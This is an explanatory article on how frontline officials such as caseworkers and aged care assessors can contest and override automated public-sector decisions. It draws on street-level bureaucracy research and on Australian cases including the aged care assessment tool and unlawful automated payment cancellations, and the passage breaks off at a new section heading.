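# How frontline officials can question and reverse automated decisions

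## Frontline officials, automated decisions and discretion

Agencies that pay benefits, assess care needs or process visas decide very large numbers of cases, and computers now produce many of the results. A frontline official is a public employee or contractor who handles individual cases and meets or speaks to the people affected, such as a welfare caseworker, benefit assessor or immigration officer. An automated result is the score, recommendation, classification or decision that a computer system produces for a case. Agencies often put an official between the automated result and the person it concerns, on the theory that a human will catch the mistakes. Sometimes the official can, but in other cases there is only nominal review, meaning human review that exists on paper but cannot change results, or almost never does so when it should.

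Agencies automate decisions with several kinds of system. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on welfare automation, separates static, rule-based systems such as decision trees from dynamic ones such as chatbots that use large language models (AI systems that generate text). Agencies also use statistical risk scores, which estimate from past cases how likely, for example, a claim is to be fraudulent. The type of system affects what errors to look for. A rule-based calculator goes wrong when its code misstates the law or someone enters a wrong figure, whereas a risk score can be wrong about a person even when every figure is right and the software works as intended.

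### One claim, from the form to the court

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows the Dutch student grant system through several decades of automation. A student's grant might, for example, depend on the income of her parents, who keep a small shop. The computer calculates the grant by applying fixed rules.

She fills in a form, and a clerk types her answers into the computer. In later versions, she enters them herself, and the system collects her parents' income from the tax authority. If the income figure is wrong, it is easiest to correct at this stage, because nobody has relied on it yet.

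The calculator then works out the grant without anyone handling the claim. The designers who turned the statute into code have already shaped the outcome, because they had to decide what the statute's words meant. On travel expenses, they chose a reading that the administrative court later rejected.

In the early 1980s an officer reviewed the computer's proposal and accepted or rejected it. This review is the natural place for an override, in which an official replaces an automated result with a different one in a single case, or for escalation, in which the official passes the case to someone with more authority. From 1986 there was no such review. Officials typed in the forms, and the computer decided the claim and printed the decision.

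The student learns the result from a letter. The letter helps her only if she can tell from it what went wrong and whom to contact, and agencies do not always make that easy. The Dutch collection agency for traffic fines, for example, at first left its telephone number off the penalty notice. If she files a formal objection, a member of the objections department looks at her claim. After that, she can go to the administrative court. If she succeeds at either stage, her win counts as a reversal, meaning a changed outcome that takes effect for the affected person, only once the agency corrects its records and pays her.

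The form, the officer's desk, the objection and the court are contestation points, places in the decision process where someone can question a result and change it if it is wrong. The 1986 reform removed one of them, the officer's desk, so no person assessed a claim unless the student objected. Finding errors in finished decisions therefore fell largely to students.

### Why officials have discretion at all

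The missing officer had discretion, meaning room to choose between lawful outcomes in a particular case. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky outlined a theory of "street-level bureaucrats" in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969) and developed it in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). The term covers teachers, police officers, lower-court judges and welfare workers. Lipsky's central claim is that these officials make policy, because their many small decisions add up to what the agency actually does.

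Lipsky gives three reasons why frontline officials keep their discretion. Some situations are too complicated for a programmed format. Others call for a response to the individual, because the public wants compassion from its agencies as well as impartiality. Discretion also feeds officials' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the official, which helps keep the welfare state legitimate in the eyes of both. Adding rules does not reliably reduce discretion. American welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that workers could enforce them only selectively.

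How officials use their discretion depends heavily on workload. Social workers could not make the home visits that their agencies required. In one court that heard both felonies and misdemeanours, an observer found that 72 percent of cases took a minute or less. Officials cope by sorting people into types and letting part of their caseload go dormant. Lipsky argues that extra staff help less than one would expect because demand grows to meet supply. When Boston opened small city offices in its neighbourhoods, requests for services through complaints rose by a third. A new caseworker takes over some of each colleague's dormant files, and the colleagues keep actively working on the same number as before. If an agency counts on software to free up time for checking, that time may likewise go to more cases.

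Lipsky drew on American agencies of the 1960s and 1970s, and many of his examples serve more as illustrations than as measurements. But his emphasis on working conditions over character has held up. *Revisiting coping mechanisms on the street-level* (2025), a systematic review, found that organisational and environmental factors were associated with most of the ways officials cope, while personal factors were not.

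Officials can use the same discretion to help clients or to treat them unfairly. Under US Veterans Administration rules, its hospitals could treat outpatients only if they were awaiting admission. Doctors appear to have put patients who did not need a bed into that category. When the agency allowed outpatient care, one hospital's pre-admission list fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved directly to the new programme. In 1968, the Boston housing authority tried to integrate its projects racially by requiring staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios. Staff who wanted to keep serving elderly poor whites told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, and files of other applicants went missing. Both the doctors and the housing staff used an exception in the rules to get the result they thought right, so giving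 officials the power to override automated decisions does not in itself protect clients.

### Discretion moves to the designers

Before automation, Dutch grant officers closely fit Lipsky's description of frontline officials. They telephoned students to ask how they were getting on, and estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

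Mechanisation began in the mid-1960s with storing records and printing decisions. It spread because each automated step forced the agency to standardise the one before it. A printed template needs fixed categories, which need a standard assessment, which needs standard data. According to Bovens and Zouridis, the agency passed through three forms as a result.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
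|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the computer | Supports the official | Leads the work | Decides |
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Staff at the agency's core | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Legal rules | Open, ample discretion | Detailed, little discretion | Detailed, no discretion in execution |

When decisions are automated, discretion passes to the designers, legal staff and IT experts who decide how to define a vague term or link two databases, and their choices bind every claimant. In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) points out that this makes correction harder, because an official could soften a rule for one person, while softening a coded rule means redesigning the system. Dedyaev gives the example of Michigan, which needed only a single administrative decision to switch on MiDAS,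 a system for detecting fraud in unemployment benefits. MiDAS falsely accused tens of thousands of people, and undoing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

The change has advantages. Sewing or cars don't affect an automated calculation. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in comparable agencies by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems (rule-based programs that apply legal criteria) fully supported them. The same research found most errors where the system covered only part of the decision, because civil servants relied on it too much. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated result even when other evidence points against it. Bovens and Zouridis concede in a note that the screen-level agency, where an official looks at a computer's proposal, may be the worst of the three types.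 This type most resembles what agencies now offer as human review.

Full automation leaves no room to treat unusual cases differently. Under the old Dutch system for traffic offences, a driver who proved that a sign had been missing could get a reduced fine from the prosecutor. Under the automated system of 1990, the law no longer permitted this, and the agency had no means of doing it. Bovens and Zouridis propose hardship clauses, which let an agency depart from a rule when applying it would be patently unjust, and public access to the decision trees.

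Their account fits large, centralised agencies that work under laws with an if/then structure. They explicitly leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later extended the argument from rule-based calculators to organisations that use data science to direct their resources and interventions.

### Does technology curtail discretion or enable it?

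Others doubt that frontline officials lose this much discretion. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, Buffat (2015) named the two positions the curtailment thesis, that technology reduces or abolishes frontline discretion, and the enablement thesis, that technology also gives frontline workers resources they can use.

The Dutch histories are the most concrete evidence for curtailment because they show which tasks officials lost and when. Busch and Henriksen (2018) provide broader evidence from a review of 44 articles on "digital discretion", the use of computerised routines and analyses to influence or replace human judgement. They concluded that street-level work is shrinking as officials operate computers instead of meeting clients. They argue that this change can strengthen ethical and democratic values while it weakens professional and relational ones.

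In *Digital Discretion Acceptance and Impact in Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Busch (2019) studied judges and tax caseworkers in Norway and then surveyed 125 officials from several agencies. Some officials complied with the new digital tools, some adapted them to their own purposes, and some defied them. Professional identity best predicted how much importance officials attached to discretion, followed by the complexity of their decisions. The survey is small and measures attitudes, so it is better evidence that officials resist limits on their discretion than that they succeed.

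De Boer and Raaphorst (2023) come closest to a direct test. Using survey and factual data on 549 Dutch inspectors, they found that automation reduced the discretion inspectors felt they had. It also made their enforcement style both more legalistic and more accommodating, but the loss of felt discretion did not explain this change. De Boer and Raaphorst conclude that they have no empirical evidence for curtailment. This is compatible with their first finding because an inspector can feel more constrained and still accommodate people more.

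Later reviews have not settled the disagreement between the curtailment and enablement theses. Northcott (2025), in *Automating street-level discretion*, still calls the extent of the influence unclear. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* offers the most useful suggestion, tracing differences between sectors to how they made decisions before automation. On that view, each thesis is right about different workplaces. Curtailment describes a grant office that applies if/then rules to large numbers of forms, while enablement is more plausible in a courtroom, where a database informs a judge who still has to decide.

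### Three roles for the official

It therefore helps to ask what part the official plays in a given result. Busch distinguishes three degrees of automation, each with an invented name and a different job for the official.

In an "infocracy" the computer supplies information and perhaps a list of options, and the official makes the decision. Disagreeing takes little effort, because the official has to write a decision either way. In a "canocracy" the computer analyses the options and carries out the decision unless an official overrules it. The official's job is to approve, and doing nothing counts as agreeing. In a "robocracy" the computer decides alone. Officials may remain, but only to supply inputs, as Dutch form processors did after 1986. The dispute over Australia's aged care assessment tool is also about this arrangement.

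Job titles don't reliably show what role an official has. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) reserves the term "human intervention" for a person with both the competence and the authority to change the output. An official who only confirms proposals may lack these. Someone who only supplies inputs, however, can have more influence than the agency intends, by choosing the answers that will produce the right result. This technique is old, and the Veterans Administration doctors used it with paper categories. But it leaves no record of disagreement, so the agency never learns that its rule was failing.

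### Who can contest a decision

Officials and the people affected by automated decisions can both help correct them, and scholars disagree about which group "contestability" concerns. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) apply the term to the affected person, and define it as giving that person enough information to form a basis for demanding that the agency revoke the decision. They separate it from justification, which concerns whether an agency should use a model at all, and from recourse, which tells people what to change to get a better decision next time. For example, a letter telling an applicant that a smaller parental income would have brought a grant offers a kind of recourse, but is an inefficient way for the applicant to discover that the agency had the wrong income on file.

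*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) also starts from the individual, and defines precisely when a decision based on a machine-learning score is wrong. To apply its definitions to benefit fraud, suppose an agency holds data x̃ about a claimant, its model uses them to estimate the probability of fraud p̂(x̃), and the agency flags the claimant if this estimate exceeds a threshold τ. The decision is *epistemically* contestable if the true probability, given the claimant's true data, falls on the other side of τ. It is *normatively* contestable if the claimant committed no fraud. An honest claimant whose accurate data really do look suspicious can therefore contest the decision normatively but not epistemically.

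On this account, three kinds of evidence can justify a reversal: evidence that equally well-supported models disagree about the person, that the agency holds an incorrect value, or that it neglected a fact that would overturn the result. A claimant can rarely show that the models disagree without access to them. But a caseworker with the file open and the claimant in the room is well placed to find an incorrect value or a missing fact, which is a good reason to include staff.

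*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) takes a wider view of who can contest a decision. In 43 real disputes, it found challenges from affected individuals, public-interest groups, regulators, and professional and employee collectives, some of which acted before anyone was harmed. The employees mostly contested whole systems, so this is not direct evidence about a caseworker who disputes one client's result. Still, under the narrow definition only the affected person can contest, so an error stands whenever that person is too ill, busy or confused to object. Staff can start a correction without being asked, but they can also decline to, as Boston's housing applicants discovered, so claimants also need a way to contest decisions themselves.

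### What an effective check requires

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person overseeing an automated system is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. For a benefits official, causal power depends first on whether the rules and the software permit a different result, and whether the later stages of the process let it reach the claimant's bank account. It also includes being able to warn others about faults in the system, since an official who can correct one case but cannot alert anyone to the faulty rule behind it can reduce very little of the risk.

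**Epistemic access** means having sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. An override button does not help officials who cannot tell whether a result is wrong.

**Self-control** means being able to choose any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion destroys it, and so does work too dull to hold anyone's attention.

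The last condition is **fitting intentions**, meaning that the overseer must want to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone's interests. Boston's housing staff amply met the other three conditions. Incentives also matter. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report after each override may let a result stand if they think they could not explain their objection well enough. The burden of disagreeing can therefore affect whether officials act on what they know. Whether their overrides improve decisions is a separate, empirical question.

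The conditions are a conceptual proposal, and each can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting. The conditions also describe an individual, but much of what an individual can do depends on the workplace. Sztandar-Sztanderska argues in *How Context Matters* that research on welfare staff has concentrated on cognitive limits and neglected the context that shapes their supervision. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) begins to address the workplace by translating the conditions into features of a job, such as autonomy and a task stimulating enough to keep people alert.

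An official who lacks these conditions may still have to answer for the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator nearest to a failure absorbs the blame despite having had little control over events, which protects the technological system and the organisation behind it. The Dutch grant officers of the early 1980s were at risk of this because they were formally responsible for assessing each application but in practice pressed a button to accept what the computer had decided.

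Sterz and colleagues give a reason to call such blame misplaced. They hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it, so an official who could not have changed a result is not responsible for it, even if they signed it. People in this position seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which a drone crashed under human oversight. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. This is evidence of how overseers see themselves, but the public and the employer may see them differently, and have some reason to. Green (2022) argues that policies requiring human oversight let vendors and agencies shirk accountability for the harm their algorithms do.

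## Whether officials are allowed to change the result

An official can correct a wrong result only if the law, the agency's internal guidance and the software all allow it. The law may give officials a choice that the software doesn't offer, or the software may include an override button that the agency tells staff not to use. Australia has recent examples of both, the first in unemployment benefits and the second in aged care.

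### How the Integrated Assessment Tool sets a funding level

In February 2021 a royal commission, or public inquiry, recommended that Australia assess older people for aged care through a single process. In response, the federal health department developed the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that uses algorithms. Since 1 November 2025, its result has fixed how much ongoing help an older person can get from Support at Home, the national programme that funds care in people's homes. The programme has eight ongoing funding levels.

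Assessors work for organisations that hold government contracts. The national audit office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* puts the value of these contracts at $1.5 billion over five years. The assessor interviews the older person, fills in the questionnaire and recommends services. An assessment delegate then makes the formal decision under the Aged Care Act 2024.

As part of the questionnaire, the assessor can use one or more of 11 validated clinical instruments, which are standard tests of matters such as mobility or memory. Documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information describe how the algorithm turns the answers into a level:

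1. It identifies what the person can and cannot do.
2. It takes account of how well the person's existing help already meets those needs.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and similar help.

The output is one of the eight levels, a place in the separate Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or a finding that the person is ineligible for ongoing help at home. Another algorithm assigns people to priority categories for Support at Home.

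Two widowers might both struggle to shower, but one has a daughter next door who helps him every morning. Because more of his needs are already met, he may get a lower level. If his daughter is about to move away and the assessor does not record this, the level will be wrong even though the algorithm worked as designed.

The audit office calls the IAT's algorithm rules-based, and most of it is. However, a department official explained in an internal email of October 2025 that the adjustment for compounding factors uses regression equations, which are formulas with weights derived from patterns in earlier data. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two steps but not these equations. The IAT therefore combines fixed rules with a statistical model, and it can make the kinds of errors that either can make.

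### What the law, the guidance and the software each allow

Section 78 of the Act requires delegates to decide a person's level by the criteria, methods or procedures in the Rules. Section 81-10 of the Rules defines the criteria for each level. The department interprets section 81-10 as allowing no ongoing level other than the one the algorithm produces.

The department put this reading into a new edition of its assessment manual, released just before the new system began. An assessor who plans to recommend ongoing home support must accept the algorithm's result. In its message to staff, the department said they should not, for example, move someone from level 3 to level 4. Assessors may still override the result to recommend residential care or a short-term pathway, such as restorative, end-of-life or transition care. The department made no exception for First Nations people, though it told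 assessors to consider the culturally appropriate instruments within the tool.

The software was more permissive. According to the department's briefing, an assessor who overrode a classification would be prompted for a reason, but the briefing mentions no block on forbidden changes. The department planned instead to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessor's employer through contract management. It promised to be "supportive and educational" while people adjusted. Eight months later, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 7* (2026) still had a section on overriding the tool's recommendation.

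The override button appears to work, but on the department's reading of the law, a home support level chosen with it would have no legal basis. This makes it a subtler pseudo-option than Sterz and colleagues' broken stop button. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reads the law the same way. Giving assessors back the power to override would therefore require changing the Act or the Rules, not just the manual.

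An assessor's options depend on why the result is wrong. Suppose the tool puts a woman at level 3 and her assessor thinks she needs level 4. If someone recorded an answer incorrectly, the delegate can request a correction within 42 days of the decision. *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, June 2026) lists the ability to correct assessment errors among recent changes to the tool, so the original procedure may not have covered every mistake. If all the answers are right and the level is still too low, the assessor cannot change the level directly. When a client, assessor or delegate disagrees with the result, the only remedy the department's briefing offers is a review, which the client or a registered supporter must request in writing within 28 days of receiving the decision.

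The people who know most about the case therefore cannot start the process that might correct the result. An assessor can presumably tell the woman that she may ask for a review, but the woman has to request it herself, and she was assessed because she is old and needs help.

### The case for binding results, and what the trial tested

The government mainly argues that people with the same needs should get the same support. The department's briefing says the algorithm gives people with similar characteristics and functional needs the same funding. If assessors can raise a level, two people with identical needs may get different budgets because one had a more generous assessor. Limited funding strengthens this argument, since money given to one person is not available to another. The favouritism of Boston's housing staff shows the worry is realistic.

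The other argument for banning overrides is speed. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Minister Butler, doorstop* (2026), a press conference transcript, records Sam Rae, the aged care minister, saying that waiting times had fallen and accuracy had improved. But the ban probably accounts for little of the time saved. An assessor still has to meet the person and complete the questionnaire, and changing a level at the end takes little extra time unless someone has to review the change. Speed is a reason to use a standard digital tool, but an agency can use one without making its results binding.

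Equal treatment also depends on the algorithm measuring need well. If it systematically misses a certain kind of need, everyone with that need gets the same inadequate level. The Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) claimed that the tool consistently underestimates need, including for people with motor neurone disease, a condition that progressively paralyses the body. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reported that Ageing Australia, an industry body, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. These examples are good evidence that some results look wrong to people who work in aged care, but we can't tell from them how common such results are, because nobody collected them as a sample.

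Each of the 11 clinical instruments has its own error rate, and expert commentary in Aged Care Insite argues that these errors compound when the tool combines them. They may, but errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Researchers could settle this by checking whether the combined result predicts the services people go on to need and how they fare, but the commentary says no study has done so. The commentary also warns that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would, and says the government removed the override against expert advice. One of the system's designers is also unhappy with it.

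The department has answered such criticism by citing a large trial. In the three months from April 2023, assessors completed 22,002 assessments with the new questionnaire, and the department used the data to design the classification system. It hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. The review, which has limits, is among the released documents.

Taylor Fry examined whether the data were complete, valid and representative enough to build a classification system, but did not examine the resulting model. It based its opinion mainly on the assumption that the system would at first run alongside funding assessments and not directly determine funding, an approach it called prudent for any classification system meant for funding. It also considered it important that a human might still make the final decision. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to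 remove that human.

Some parts of the questionnaire also produced less data than the total suggests. Assessors used the scales for incontinence and depression in under 3 percent of cases. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for them, in which case the questionnaire was working as intended. Assessors also seldom used the tests of cognition in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important. The early data may therefore include little about cognitive needs, which critics now fear the algorithm underestimates.

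The consultants understood that further testing would help determine how far a human kept final responsibility. But the department told a Senate inquiry that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override, well over a year before the new system started. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that David Pocock, an independent senator, asked at the hearing what the point of the assessors was if they could not override the algorithm, and was told that they were there to run the tool.

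The department points to 22,000 live trials, while Aged Care Guide reports evidence to another Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its rollout. Both claims can be true, because the 2023 trial tested the questions and supplied data for the algorithm, which is different from trialling the finished algorithm to decide people's funding.

### What the review figures can show

Older people and their supporters made 989 requests for review under the new system, up from 170 in the whole of the previous year. Of the 606 that the department had finalised, reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, according to Aged Care Guide. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The remaining 65 have no reported outcome.

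Reviewers changed 59 percent of the 224 decisions they are known to have either affirmed or changed, and 22 percent of all finalised requests. Neither percentage is an error rate for assessments in general, because people ask for a review when they think they have a good case, and many others with a wrong result may never ask. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so if numbers since then are similar, only a tiny fraction of people have sought a review. That could mean most people are satisfied, or equally that a written request within 28 days is too much for someone who is frail or confused.

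The large increase is also hard to interpret because the new Act, the new programme and the ban on overrides all took effect on the same day, and any of them could have led more people to complain. Withdrawals are ambiguous too, since a person may withdraw after getting a better result some other way, or may give up.

The most serious limitation is that a review may be unable to correct a level that is wrong for the person if the answers behind it are right. If section 81-10 allows only the level that follows from the answers, it presumably constrains a reviewer as much as a delegate. The reviewer can find that an answer was wrong or a fact was missing, which may change the level, but a reviewer who agrees with every answer would have to affirm it. An affirmed decision therefore shows only that someone applied the rules correctly. The figures are very little help in evaluating the assessors'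 main complaint, which is that correct answers can produce an inappropriate level.

### Proposals to restore the override

By April 2026 the Ombudsman had opened an investigation. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the human rights and age discrimination commissioners supported the investigation and called human oversight, transparency and review essential. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, compared the tool to Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts. In June the government announced a three-month review of the tool but left human oversight out of the review.

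The Senate then passed a bill on 2 July 2026 to restore the override. The Coalition, the Greens and Pocock sponsored the bill, and the governing Labor party opposed it. On the same day, Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae had promised a new oversight mechanism of the government's own. Aged Care Insite reports that the Senate has also backed a non-binding Greens motion calling on the government to replace the tool with one that clinicians design. The bill would bind the government, but it also needs to pass the House of Representatives, as the Coalition politician Wallace acknowledged in *Coalition wins Senate backing to restore human judgement to aged care assessments*. It had evidently not become law by late October, when the Ombudsman recommended legislation with a similar purpose.

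The Ombudsman published that recommendation on 26 October 2026 in a report that found the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the main concern was that assessors could not change results even when they judged them clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman also found that public information did not adequately explain how answers produce a result. The department had not complied with two recommendations from the Robodebt royal commission, one on explaining automated decisions and letting people have them reviewed, and the other on having a body monitor and audit them.

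The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box" without more transparency. A year earlier, the department official who described the regression equations had written that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could scrutinise it. The two used the term differently. Someone with the equations can work out exactly why a person got level 3, which is not true of many machine-learning systems, but outsiders did not have the equations. The Ombudsman welcomed the information the department published about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but could not yet tell whether experts could use it to reproduce results.

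The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or estimate how many people received a wrong one. The finding is about the design of the process, and would stand even if the algorithm turned out to be fairly accurate. The department replied that the 2023 trial and the 200,000 assessments of 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman pointed out that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

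There are now three proposals for letting a human change a result, and they differ in who could do it and when.

| Proposal | Who could act | Grounds | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | Qualified assessors | The tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority | Passed the Senate in July |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | Assessment delegates | The result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests | The department "noted" it |
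| Government's review route | Not yet clear | Exceptional circumstances | Expected to begin in January 2027 |

The Senate bill addresses only results that are too low, so on average overrides under it could only increase funding and priority. This protects older people from an assessor who wants to save money, but leaves overly generous results uncorrected. The Ombudsman's version would cover any inappropriate result, whether too low or too generous. It would give the power to override to delegates, who make the formal decision but may not have met the person, so it would work best if they listened to the assessors who have.

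The government's route is the narrowest. In response to the Ombudsman, the department pointed to an escalation process for complex cases, which would let staff pass a case upwards but not decide it. Its usefulness will depend on how the department defines "exceptional". If the term covers only rare conditions such as motor neurone disease, someone with an ordinary case and a wrong result will still have no one who can change it. An independent review of the classification and the priority mechanisms is due to report in the first half of 2027.

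### When the law changes and the software does not

In aged care, the software still appears to let officials change the result, although the law forbids it. Australia's unemployment system had the opposite problem. The Targeted Compliance Framework is a rule-based system that checks whether people on unemployment payments attend appointments with their employment service provider and look for work, and penalises those who do not. In 2022 a new law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment, so cancellation was no longer supposed to be automatic, but the agencies that ran the system did not change the software to match.

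The software continued to cancel payments by itself. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that it had unlawfully cancelled 964 payments between April 2022 and July 2024. Anderson said the errors had probably had a "catastrophic impact" on vulnerable people. The failure was mainly administrative. Parliament changed the policy, but nobody updated the software, so its automatic cancellations under the old policy became unlawful. The article describes the cause as an IT error, which is true in a sense.

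All 964 decisions were made without the discretion the law required. An official who looked at the cases might reasonably have cancelled some of the payments anyway, but nobody can now say which ones. This difficulty is common when discretion was missing. An incorrect calculation can be redone years later, but an official who asks today why someone missed an appointment in 2022 may not get a reliable answer.

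The case also shows why giving officials legal discretion is not enough. Nobody needed to forbid them to use it, because the software acted before they had a decision to make, so they had no result to disagree with and no chance to intervene. In terms of Busch's three degrees of automation, Parliament had legislated for decisions involving an official, but the agencies were still running a "robocracy".

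The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) shares responsibility for the system with the payments agency, Services Australia. In its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepted all the recommendations of the Ombudsman's first report. The Ombudsman released a second report on 9 December 2025. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepted the recommendations that applied to the department and noted that Services Australia shared responsibility for some of them. When two agencies share responsibility, a change in the law is more likely to be left out of the code, because each agency can assume that the other is dealing with it.

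The second report linked stigma against welfare recipients to unlawful suspensions of their payments, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). The government announced $44 million to fix known problems in the system, and most of it will pay for human decision-makers who can consider individual circumstances. Welfare advocates criticised the response. Amending the law cost little, but using the new power takes staff, and the sum gives some idea of what that costs.

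### Overriding through the inputs

Officials who cannot change a result sometimes change what goes into the computer instead, much as the Veterans Administration doctors did with paper categories.

*Displacement as Regulation* (2017), by the Canadian legal scholar Jennifer Raso, studies caseworkers in Ontario Works, the province's means-tested social assistance programme. The caseworkers used case-management software that applied fixed rules to the information they entered. When they believed a decision it produced was wrong in law, some of them adjusted the information until the software produced the one they thought was correct. Raso concludes that the caseworkers still had discretion over benefits, but the software had moved it to data entry, where managers and clients were less likely to see it.

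Saxena and Guha found something similar in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2024), based on a two-year ethnography of an American child welfare agency. Caseworkers collected information about families and entered it into several algorithms. One used scores for a child's needs to help set foster parents' payments. Caseworkers learned to raise the scores so that foster parents would get enough money to keep looking after the child. They also did a lot of unpaid repair work to keep cases moving when the algorithms disrupted the agency's processes, and decisions became less consistent as a result.

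The foster care example shows how a well-meant adjustment can harm later decisions. A higher score gets the foster parents more money, but it also records the child as more troubled than they are. That record will then mislead anyone who uses it to choose a school, a therapist or a new home for the child. An open override would have avoided this, because the caseworker could have left the scores alone and changed the payment.

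Both are qualitative studies of particular workplaces, so they show that officials do this and why, but not how often it happens in other agencies. There is also no direct evidence here that Australian aged care assessors do it. But the conditions are favourable, because the IAT gives assessors no say over the level while relying on their judgement for almost every answer that determines it. In its briefing, the department responded to the concern that assessors were losing their clinical judgement by saying that they would use it to complete the tool.

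Some of this is legitimate. An assessor who expects the tool to miss a woman's memory problems should add a memory test, because it gives the algorithm accurate information it would otherwise lack. But an assessor who records that she cannot wash herself, when she can, has falsified the assessment. Many real cases fall between the two. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether a person who manages to shower on good days "needs help" with showering, and one who knows that the answer will decide between level 3 and level 4 may lean towards the answer that gives the higher level without feeling dishonest.

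This hidden form of override also treats people unequally. It helps those whose official knows how the system works, is willing to take the risk and thinks they deserve the effort. A new assessor may not know which answers matter, and a cautious one may refuse to adjust them. Articulate or likeable clients probably do better, as they did under the old discretion, but now nobody has to give a reason for the difference. The government defends binding results as a way of treating like cases alike, but if assessors respond by adjusting answers, the inequality will remain and be harder to see.

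Auditors have difficulty detecting adjusted answers. When an assessor uses the IAT's override function, the software asks for a reason, so the department can count overrides and read the reasons. But if the assessor adjusts an answer instead, the record looks like an ordinary assessment whose result follows correctly from its inputs. An auditor could look for assessors whose clients score unusually high, but those assessors may just visit sicker people. Sending a second assessor to the same person would be a better test, but it would be expensive, and an honest difference of opinion could look the same as a manipulated answer.

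Publishing the algorithm makes this trade-off harder. Outside experts need the equations to check whether the tool works, but assessors can use them to see exactly which answer would move a client up a level. Secrecy would be a poor solution, because experienced staff learn this by trial and error anyway, so secrecy would mainly keep outsiders from understanding the tool. Letting assessors openly override the result would reduce the temptation to enter false answers, because they could give their real reason for choosing a different level.

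Adjusted answers also make it harder for the agency to improve its system. The Australian health department says it monitors the algorithm's results and will refine the algorithm over time. If the algorithm gives too low a level to people with a certain condition, and assessors compensate by exaggerating other problems, the final levels will look reasonable. The department may then conclude that the algorithm is working well, and may even use the exaggerated answers to set the weights in the next version. Open overrides may or may not make decisions more accurate, but they preserve the original answers and record that someone disagreed.

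## How officials notice that a result is wrong

Officials who are allowed to change a result must first suspect that it is wrong. They usually do so because they know a fact that the system lacks, such as that the widower's daughter in the aged care example is going to move.

The official also needs a rough idea of how the system reached its result, because the system may already have counted a fact that the official thinks it missed. For example, a caseworker may know of an innocent explanation for a claimant's odd pattern of addresses, but this is a reason to doubt a high fraud score only if the model used addresses. Comparing the result with the file takes time. Officials also need to learn how past cases turned out, or they can't tell which of their suspicions were justified.

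Officials can find errors more easily in rule-based calculations than in risk scores. An official who doubts a student grant can look up the parents' income, redo the sum and point to any mistake. An official given only a risk score, such as 14 out of 20, can't redo the calculation or see which facts raised the score. A single case's outcome can't prove the score wrong either. If a score means that one in three families will have a child taken into care, most families with that score will not, so one such family is consistent with the prediction.

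### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

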